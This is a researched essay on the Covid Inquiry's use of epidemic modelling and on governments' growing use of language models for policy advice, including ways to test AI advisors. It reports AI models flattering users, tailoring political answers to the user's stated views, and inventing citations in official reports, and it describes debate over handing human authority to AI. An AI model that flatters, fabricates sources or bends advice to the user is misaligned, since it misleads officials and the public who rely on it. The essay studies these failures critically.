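Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chaired the UK's Covid inquiry, published her findings on political decisions in November 2025. She judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She praised SAGE, which met 105 times, for giving high-quality advice under intense pressure, and thought the group needed no fundamental change.

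Hallett was more critical of how people joined the groups and what officials asked of them. A member of SPI-M-O testified that modellers from Imperial and the London School dominated the panel, which in his view made the advice less robust. Vallance said that requests for very specific scenarios had overwhelmed the panel. He also said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer, the BBC reported.

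The most serious gap was in economic modelling. The Inquiry found little of substance in any of the four nations, which made it harder for ministers to weigh one harm against another. In its summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry also found economic and social advice much less transparent than scientific advice. Ministers' claim to be "following the science" gave the false impression that SAGE alone was behind their decisions, and may have contributed to threats against scientists.

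Joint models were possible. Medley cites a 2022 model that combined the spread of infection with health economics, and says nobody asked SPI-M-O for one during the epidemic. The Treasury decided not to use integrated models of this kind, according to Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19*. Such a model would have required someone to state how many lost school days or jobs were worth accepting to prevent a death. Politicians made that trade-off each time they imposed or lifted a restriction, but they have an obvious reason to avoid publishing the number.

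### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

The Inquiry's best-known number came from the Imperial group. The Inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

UnHerd (2025) immediately accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson also accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

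In a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that "established" overstated the certainty. It had also asked Neil Ferguson what his group had simulated, and learned that in the model both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March began a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated effect of moving both sets of measures, but the summary attributed it to the lockdown alone. The difference matters because critiques of the lockdown, including *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that infections were already falling before it began.

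In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the wording was "too definitive" and promised stricter checks on future summaries. He noted that the full report uses "estimated" and "could have", and that the scientific paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures were moved as well as the lockdown. He stood by the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence and not on one model. This reasoning supports the general conclusion better than it supports the figure.

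The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. Medley accepts that the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented more deaths in the first wave, but says a smaller first wave makes later waves more likely and larger. The number of lives saved over the whole pandemic would therefore also depend on later restrictions and vaccines. Ben Ireland (2025) reports in *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* that the Inquiry concluded earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

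The UK Government's response to the Module 2 report (2026), published in March, broadly agreed with the recommendations and did not discuss the 23,000 estimate. The government promised to refresh its register of scientific experts and make selection more diverse, and it has drafted plans for a central taskforce to coordinate data and analysis in a future pandemic. Hallett had also asked it to publish scientific, economic and social advice routinely during emergencies. It promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but made no equivalent promise for economic advice, and said the government of the day would have to weigh the risks of disclosure.

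## How governments began to use AI for policy advice, 2023 to 2026

Language models began to reach lawmakers while scientists and ministers were still giving evidence to the Covid Inquiry about epidemic models. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law that stops the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. After it took effect, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, revealed that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the text. He had not told his colleagues because he thought they would refuse to vote on it. The council's president called this a dangerous precedent. The council had already accepted the text on its merits, so the complaint was more about legitimacy than quality.

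Governments have announced many AI tools since then. User counts and documents that officials wrote with a tool are better evidence of use than press releases, and most of the use documented this way is fairly modest.

### Summarising evidence and consultations

Officials mostly use language models to summarise. In Britain, a government unit called the Incubator for AI (i.AI) built Redbox, which summarises policy documents and the submissions that officials write for ministers. Computer Weekly reported that Redbox had more than 1,000 users across the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At a civil service event in 2024, staff gave Redbox a document on the electricity grid's problems and had it pick out ideas for improvement from a report by the energy regulator. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks such tools are already useful in policy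 work but that it is unclear how officials can best use them.

The same unit built Consult, which groups the responses to a public consultation by theme. The government says Consult works a thousand times faster than human analysts. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, it runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The Scottish Government tried it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the British government reported that the results nearly matched those of officials. That is good evidence that Consult can count common opinions, but an accurate table of themes can still leave out a flaw in the plan that only one respondent spotted.

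Other tools are still at the pilot stage. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built Policy Atlas to find and combine research on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care have tried it, some on live policy questions.

Officials also have to choose how to analyse their documents with a model. They can paste one consultation response into a chat window, run a whole archive through a commercial model, or use a statistical model to map an archive too large to read. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) tried four methods on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. The methods differ in speed, cost, depth and how closely a person can supervise them. Turobov and Coyle want officials to treat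 the choice as a governance decision because it affects what evidence a government acts on.

British evaluations of general office assistants had mixed results. In late 2024 about 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade examined its own trial more closely and found no solid evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. In its timed exercises, people who used Copilot to analyse data in Excel were slower and did worse work. The second evaluation deserves more weight because staff can misjudge how much time they save.

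### A budget model built with AI

Documented uses of AI to build policy models are rarer, but one comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In RAND's *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Wenger explains how his team uses AI to analyse the US tax code line by line. The researchers split the text into small pieces and train the software to label them, for example by whether a clause applies to companies and, if so, to which legal type. They then link the labelled provisions to tax forms and to data on the people and firms that fill them in. They have to update the labels and links whenever Congress changes the law. Wenger admits that the team built the tool before asking what to do with it.

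A tax lawyer can compare any label with the clause it describes, so outsiders could check this use of AI, at least by sampling. Vague wording is harder to handle, such as when Congress writes "significant increase" without defining it. The team plans to link such phrases to the regulations in which officials defined them.

RAND's most surprising budget result, which owes little to AI, concerns a bipartisan proposal to give workers without an employer's pension plan a government savings plan with matching contributions. RAND found that the plan would pay for itself over 25 years because retirees with savings would rely less on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Wenger says an ordinary Congressional Budget Office estimate would not show this because it covers only ten years.

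He mentions yearly returns of 5, 7 or 8 percent, and the choice matters. If someone saves the same amount every year:

savings = yearly amount × ((1 + return)^years − 1) ÷ return

A hypothetical investment of $1,000 a year for 25 years grows to about $47,700 at a 5 percent return and about $73,100 at 8 percent. A more detailed map of the tax code does not help anyone decide which return to expect. RAND also does not have to follow the current-law rule, so it can publish one estimate that assumes a tax cut expires and another that assumes it continues. Having both helps readers, but the 2025 tax bill already had two such estimates, and the dispute was over which one should count.

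### Drafting laws and giving second opinions

AI comes closest to the decision when it drafts or recommends policy. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US House, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. It had prepared the plan with the "Byrd Bot", an AI tool named after the Senate rule that bars provisions without a budgetary effect from reconciliation bills. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the committee developed the bot to search documents and generate text that complies with the rule. In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had found several Republican priorities ineligible for reconciliation. Jodey Arrington, the House Budget Committee chairman, hoped the bot would help Republicans "better anticipate those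 challenges".

Drafters of the Affordable Care Act had already written provisions around the budget office's known methods. A bot makes such tailoring easier and lets staff try many more wordings. The parliamentarian's rulings would also provide an unusually clear test of the bot, because she rules on disputed provisions one by one. But she could do so only if Republicans brought a second reconciliation bill to the Senate, and many of them doubted in January that they would. Arrington described the bot as a way to get policies past the rule, and he did not suggest that it chose the cuts.

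Some politicians ask a chatbot for advice. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that he did not enter sensitive information. That addresses concerns about secrecy but not Dignum's objection, since Swedes cannot see what he asked or whether an answer changed his mind. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, under freedom-of-information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The records were mildly embarrassing, but they let the public judge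 how much the chatbot mattered.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" that would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. The claim about tenders was only a promise, and the government did not explain how people would supervise the system or stop someone manipulating it. That December a court placed the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest, while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging there. The people who run the system could still decide which bids it receives, however capable the software is. The United Arab Emirates had announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write its laws, with a target of speeding up the process by 70 percent.

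Diella had the title of minister, but the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. British ministers are similarly responsible for their officials' decisions under the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 court case and treats an official's decision as the minister's own. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, restated it in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November (Romeo, 2026), and called it the core principle under which the service works today. It follows that a minister answers for what an official decides with a chatbot's help, even if neither of them could explain the advice. But the principle assumes that an official decided something, which becomes doubtful if the official only forwards what the software produced.

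### Reports with invented references

The clearest failures so far involve references to works that do not exist. In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He also found other invented works and a made-up quotation from a judgment about "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

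The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in August. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system, and the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance and the recommendations had not changed. Rudge answered that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on a flawed and undisclosed method. His argument is stronger, because if the recommendations stayed the same after their sources were removed, readers need to know what supported them, and they cannot learn that from a corrected list of references.

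Other governments have published similar mistakes:

| Document | What was wrong | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's draft policy on phones in schools, 2024 | Four of six references were to studies that do not exist | The news site Alaska Beacon | The education commissioner said she had used AI for a first draft; some errors remained in the version the state board voted on |
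| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | At least seven cited studies do not exist | The news site NOTUS | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and officials replaced the references |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan, August 2025 | At least 15 references were to works nobody could find, including a film | The broadcaster CBC | The education department acknowledged possible errors and promised a corrected version |

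Alaska is the only case in which the person responsible said that AI had produced the false references. The other two cases are suspicious but unproved, because people invented or garbled sources long before language models existed. In November 2025 a news site in Newfoundland found false references in another Deloitte report, a health staffing plan that had cost the province about C$1.6 million. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by the recommendations and said it had used AI for a small number of citations.

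Officials had accepted all of these documents. Outsiders found the errors because Rudge happened to know the field and the journalists thought to look. An invented reference is about the easiest mistake to catch, because anyone can search for the title. That search won't reveal whether a model left out an important study or misjudged a real one, so the known cases provide little evidence of how often AI has weakened official advice. They also involve older systems. Current models can search for a source and open it before citing it, so invented references should become less common if officials use those features.

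### What leading models can do in late 2026

The Deloitte report is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested leading models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people marked the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In February, when an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own job to AI, it failed every task.

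*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Such a test does not measure policy advice as such, so even a high score would not guarantee a good briefing for a minister. A model could report nine of ten findings correctly but omit the one that would stop the policy, and one sentence stating that finding would have served the minister better. Epoch's staff also probably set a demanding standard for a busy ministry. Both of October's leading models had newer versions by the November test, so any verdict on these systems may soon be out of date.

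The same models do far better on problems where a computer can check the answer. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code at its developer, Anthropic, in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A computer can verify a formal proof or test code, but it has no equivalent way to check a recommendation to close a prison, and the results of closing one may take years to appear.

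### The case for wider use

Supporters of wider use ask people to compare AI with how governments actually make policy. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026), who used to run i.AI, recalls seeing policy made overnight in Downing Street by "four blokes from the same school", with pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. She thinks policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially to the people who would have to carry them out.

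Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. But reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22 percent more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

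Gilbert's other example, which cost almost nothing, is the ministry's 2022 instruction to prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". The ministry apparently didn't consult sixty years of research on how labels affect people. Gilbert concedes that she can find no study showing that the word itself reduces reoffending, but she argues that with a good process the ministry would have found the research, weighed it and made the judgement openly.

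The labelling example supports her case better than the larger example of the probation reform. A tool like Policy Atlas could plausibly have found the research on labelling in an afternoon. In the probation reform, the ministry had already heard the objections. Staff had objected from the start, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment scheme could not work. An AI advisor that repeated these objections would have been even easier to ignore than the committee.

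Gilbert has also argued that experts often rely on confidence more than accuracy. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) describes a conference where she cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasts by 284 experts and told of policy experts who had dismissed her data models. The criticism is fair, but language models also write confidently whether or not they are right. Her practical advice is more cautious. In *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, an interview with Rutkowska, she recommended starting from a problem that officials need to solve, not from the technology.

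Michael Padfield of i.AI was more optimistic. In *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* (2025), he predicted that new tools would let officials detect problems with a policy early. That would help where the signs exist and nobody has put them together, but no tool could have shortened the two-year wait for the reoffending figures.

### The case for caution

Those who urge caution say that governments are adopting AI faster than the evidence justifies. In *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, finds "very little evidence" that AI helps with complex or contested policy work. It adds that nobody has a systematic picture of where the public sector uses these tools, even within central government. It also warns against assuming that bad policy results only from a lack of evidence. The probation reform suggests that this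 warning is right.

Officials have accepted part of this criticism. In January 2025 MPs on a parliamentary committee asked Sarah Munby, then the most senior civil servant in the science and technology department, how the government could improve trust in its use of AI. She said "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*.

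Critics also worry about government's dependence on a few suppliers. Open Rights Group (2026), which campaigns on digital rights, accepts that AI could transform public services but objects that companies based abroad, with interests of their own, are shaping its use in Britain. Privacy International notes that the science department calls its arrangements with AI vendors "collaborations", not "procurement", because it expects to develop the tools further. The label matters because procurement normally brings rules on competition and disclosure. Building tools inside government only partly reduces the dependence. Civil servants wrote Consult, but they did not train the model it runs on and cannot inspect the choices the model's developer made.

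Both camps could support a tool that finds evidence and shows where it came from. They disagree about how much weight officials should give to its judgement, and in November 2026 the companies that build the models began arguing about a much larger version of this question.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said publicly of AI in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said that in many other cases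 people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of handing policy decisions to AI compare it to driverless cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. That argument works for cars because almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. But people disagree about how to weigh a child's schooling against an older person's risk of infection, so no safety record could show that an AI system had made the right choice.

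Rival executives rejected the idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect such a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

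Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it desirable in many cases to let it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also attacked his rivals for repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

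The executives largely agree in their stated positions. They want people in charge, while selling systems that do a growing share of the work. Amodei's distinction is useful, but policy advice includes both sides of it. Estimating what a permitting bill will cost is a task, while deciding whether faster construction is worth the damage to a river is part of governing.

Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This could happen without anyone handing over power, because a minister could keep signing every decision, as the law requires, while understanding less and less of the advice behind it.

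## Whether the checks used on policy models work on AI advisors

A minister who does not understand a piece of advice can still ask someone to check it. Critics and officials have learned to check policy models in six ways: they read the written assumptions, vary the inputs, compare several models, compare past results with what happened, rerun the code, and hold a named person responsible for the result. They can try all six on a language model, but some will reveal much less than they do about a policy model.

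### Written assumptions

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules are the closest thing to a list of an AI advisor's assumptions. Both documents include a rule that the model should treat disputed political questions even-handedly. A company or government department can add more specific instructions in a system prompt, which is placed before the user's question and is usually hidden from the user. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. xAI then published its prompts. A department that builds its own tool could publish its prompt from the start.

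Even complete rules leave most of the judgement to the model. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as social equity and business success, and put them to twelve leading models. The models' answers differed widely on more than 70,000 of the questions. Some of the developers' rules contradicted each other, and others could be read in several ways.

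Other values are not written in any document. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and worked out which values would best explain the choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in the United States less than one in China, and one in China less than one in Pakistan. Probably nobody at OpenAI wrote that ranking down. The result may partly reflect the method, since models that must pick one of two options sometimes pick differently when the question is asked differently.

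Officials can at least write down their own part of the work. Turobov and Coyle showed how much this part matters when they compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI, written between 2017 and 2024:

| Method | Result | Evidence for each theme |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including relationships and assumptions that the texts leave implicit | The experts' own reading |
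| Statistical model that finds words which occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations |
| Custom version of GPT-4 following a written protocol | 713 labels, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes | A quotation for every label |
| Script that sends each document to a GPT model | 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 | A quotation for every label |

All four methods found the same broad subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The script, which seemed the most automatic, treated each document separately and so produced 57 themes, many of them overlapping. The researchers needed two more rounds to merge these into nine, using their own criteria. They concluded that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". A minister who read a briefing with only the nine themes would not know that they had been merged from a longer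 list.

Turobov and Coyle therefore regard the protocol as a governance document. It sets out the model's role, the steps, the output format and the rule that every label needs a quotation. They recommend this assisted method as the default, with analysts developing the themes themselves. The 2024 model they used sometimes ignored instructions and could not process very long documents, which newer models handle much better. But even with a better model, people would still have to decide who writes the criteria. The comparison is also limited because the experts set the standard for depth, so the study could not easily show what they had missed.

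Nesta learned a similar lesson with Policy Atlas. In an early version, a language model gave each piece of evidence a single rating, and users could not tell how the tool had arrived at it. Nesta replaced the rating with explicit steps that separate the type of evidence from the score. Users can now dispute one step, such as whether a document is an evaluation, without rejecting the whole result.

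### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis is straightforward when someone has separated the inputs. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, did this for policies against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. They scored each package of policies with a formula, which in simplified form is:

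score = (α × harm reduction) − (β × cost) + (γ × public support)

Members of the public proposed and rated the policies, and the researchers estimated the costs. To estimate harm reduction, the researchers had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. A model adjusted to match the public's ratings then scored how much less serious the new stories were. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined into about 2 billion packages, so the researchers used a search program to look for good ones.

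The weights α, β and γ are value judgements, and anyone can change them. As a made-up example, suppose lessons in media literacy score 0.8 for harm reduction, 0.9 for cost and 0.4 for support, while labels on AI-written news score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. With all weights at 1, the labels score higher overall, at 0.7 to 0.3. If harm reduction counts three times as much, the lessons score higher, at 1.9 to 1.3. The real results changed in the same way. Equal weights selected a few cheap and popular measures, and a heavy weight on harm reduction selected many more. The formula shows this trade-off, but the estimate of harm reduction is still a model's rating of fiction. Barnett and colleagues stress that it measures perceived harm, which policymakers would have to follow up with ordinary evaluation.

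An official who simply asks a chatbot whether to adopt a policy has no weights to change. The official can vary the question instead. With five wordings, four descriptions of the user, three languages and 20 repetitions of each, that makes:

5 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 answers

A computer can collect these answers in an afternoon. If the model recommends the policy in 80 percent of answers to a user who supports it, and in 35 percent of answers to a user who opposes it, the official has learned that the advice depends on the user's view.

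In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on statements from a popular political quiz. The models' positions changed when the researchers paraphrased the question or let them answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that models tend to give the political answer that fits the user's description of themselves, and that larger models did this more. In a later comparison of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Those questions concerned personal conflicts, but ministers also have a familiar problem with advisers who approve too readily.

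Most studies of political slant in AI models find that they lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* reviews several of these studies. David Rozado gave 24 models eleven political tests and found that most answered to the left of centre, and a study of 43 models found that 76 percent leaned towards the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. Another found that a model's orientation changed with the language of the question. These results are a reason to test for slant, but most come from quizzes designed for people. A left-leaning or centrist score on such a quiz may not show whether a model will summarise a conservative tax plan accurately.

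The model itself also changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. Most changes are improvements. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question to about 45 models about the savings limit for American food assistance, which many states do not apply. The newer models answered it much better. Either way, a department that tested its advisor in the spring cannot assume that the same test would give the same result in the autumn.

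Rewording a question can show that an AI advisor's answer is unstable, but no number of rewordings can show that it is stable, because there are always more to try. The researchers who tested CovidSim could at least list all its inputs, which nobody can do for a question typed into a chat window.

### Ensembles

Asking several models is easy and sounds reassuring. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer to 20 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when all three err or when exactly two do:

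0.2³ + (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.104

If three models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time, and the extra models increase confidence without improving accuracy.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This is not surprising, because developers train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on the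 output of one another's models.

The Romanian study, published in March 2026, gives an example from legislation. It used 15 legislative proposals on subjects such as labour and criminal law, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. Six models received a description of each change, without the memorandum, and had to write the most likely explanation in Romanian. Each model did this five times per proposal, producing 450 texts in total. Another language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 against the official memorandum.

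| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on procedural changes and on laws that carry out European Union directives, which follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals with a particular domestic purpose, such as one that reserved money for a religious institution. For these, they gave plausible reasons that had little to do with the sponsors' actual ones. All six models did poorly on largely the same proposals, so a legislator who consulted all of them about the religious institution might get six convincing but poorly founded explanations.

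Claude Haiku usually found the right kinds of argument, but its details were less accurate and included invented article numbers and wrong dates. The study calls this a "competence trap", because a reader who sees a well-organised text in the correct legal style has less reason to look up the article numbers.

The scores should be read with caution. The judge never gave less than 3, and longer texts tended to score higher, perhaps because of their length alone. A judge trained on similar text may also miss the errors that the other models make. The official memorandum is a political document, so a model that reproduces the government's stated reasons has imitated the government well, but a legislator may need an advisor who notices that those reasons are weak. The test also covered only fifteen proposals, and newer models have replaced most of the models tested.

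Having models debate each other may not restore the missing disagreement. The Romanian study cites an experiment in which debating models moved towards left-leaning positions even when researchers assigned them opposing identities. Separate teams of people can also share errors, as the Forecast Hub's modellers did at several turning points.

### Back-tests

Forecasters can test a language model on questions that time will answer, such as whether a bill will pass by June. They often use the Brier score:

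score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast that a bill will pass scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions nobody can answer yet. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and a group of exceptionally good human forecasters scored 0.081. The institute expected models to match the human forecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

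The test has to use future events because a language model may have read about past ones. An economist can test the 1992 version of DICE against the temperatures of 2015 because it was built before they were recorded, but a language model asked to forecast the inflation of 2021 may recall it. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could reproduce exact figures for many economic variables from before its training cutoff, and that telling it to ignore later information did not reliably prevent this. Limiting a model's searches to old articles doesn't fully solve the problem either, since newspapers update pages without changing the date.

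*Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) describes a practical precaution. Mathematica, the American policy research company where the three work, gave models 35 tasks based on a large government survey. In one round the models could analyse the data, and in another they could not. A model that gives the right figure without the data has probably remembered it, so the round without data served mainly to detect leaked answers.

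The most useful back-test for policy advice is whether a model can predict how people responded to a policy. *HouseholdBench* (2026) compares models' predictions with household surveys, including what people did after tax rebates, stimulus payments, changes in unemployment insurance and the loss of a job. Many earlier studies used hypothetical policies, which cannot show whether a model would predict real behaviour. But stimulus payments are among the most studied events in economics, so a model could predict their effects well by repeating published research and still do badly on a policy that nobody has tried.

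Other tests check whether a model reads documents correctly. At RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues wrote claims about research reports and asked AI systems to judge how faithful each claim was to its report (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, 2026). They used six categories instead of true and false, so that a claim could be rated partly inaccurate, unsupported, inferred from the text or a matter of conflicting opinion. The systems chose the right category 48 to 54 percent of the time, which is far better than the roughly 17 percent expected from random guessing but still wrong about half the time.

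This is a demanding test, and calling a partly inaccurate claim "unsupported" would do less damage than calling it true. RAND tested basic configurations and suggested trying newer reasoning models and better ways of finding the relevant passages. It also tried having AI write the test claims, but the systems struggled to produce complex ones, and the researchers had to correct much of the output. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar result from a larger test, in which 15 models had to match professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 claims, again with six categories. The models did poorly even with web search, but much better when the researchers supplied selected evidence.

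None of these tests covers a recommendation. If the government cancels a new railway on a model's advice, nobody will see how many passengers it would have carried. Even if the government builds the railway, people will disagree about whether the benefits justified the cost. Budget offices have the same problem with bills that never pass, and their authority rests partly on rules Congress wrote in advance.

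### Open code

Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training, while others offer access only through their own servers. Outsiders can do much more with a downloaded model. They can keep an unchanged copy and repeat a test on it years later, run it without sending confidential documents to a company, and retrain it to see how its answers change. When a model is available only through the company's servers, the company may alter or withdraw the version that an official used.

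Even so, language models, like CovidSim, can give different results with the same settings. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a downloadable model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, even though they had switched off the random choice of words. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Tiny rounding differences, which depended on how many requests the computer processed at once, caused the variation. The team rewrote the software and got 1,000 identical answers. A government that runs its own model could make the same change.

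Being able to reproduce a language model's answer doesn't explain how the model reached it. Each number in the heating-subsidy model has a stated meaning. A language model contains billions of numbers without one, and they work in combination to produce answers on subjects as different as taxes and football, so publishing them doesn't reveal the assumptions behind a particular answer. Researchers are learning to find patterns inside language models that correspond to recognisable ideas. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. But nobody can yet use such methods to list all the assumptions behind a recommendation on pensions.

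Most companies that release a model's weights keep the training data to themselves, so outsiders can't see what the model learned from. One scientist checked the code of Imperial's epidemic model in a few weeks and repeated the whole calculation. But a critic would need the data to repeat the training of a leading language model, and more computing power than almost any university has.

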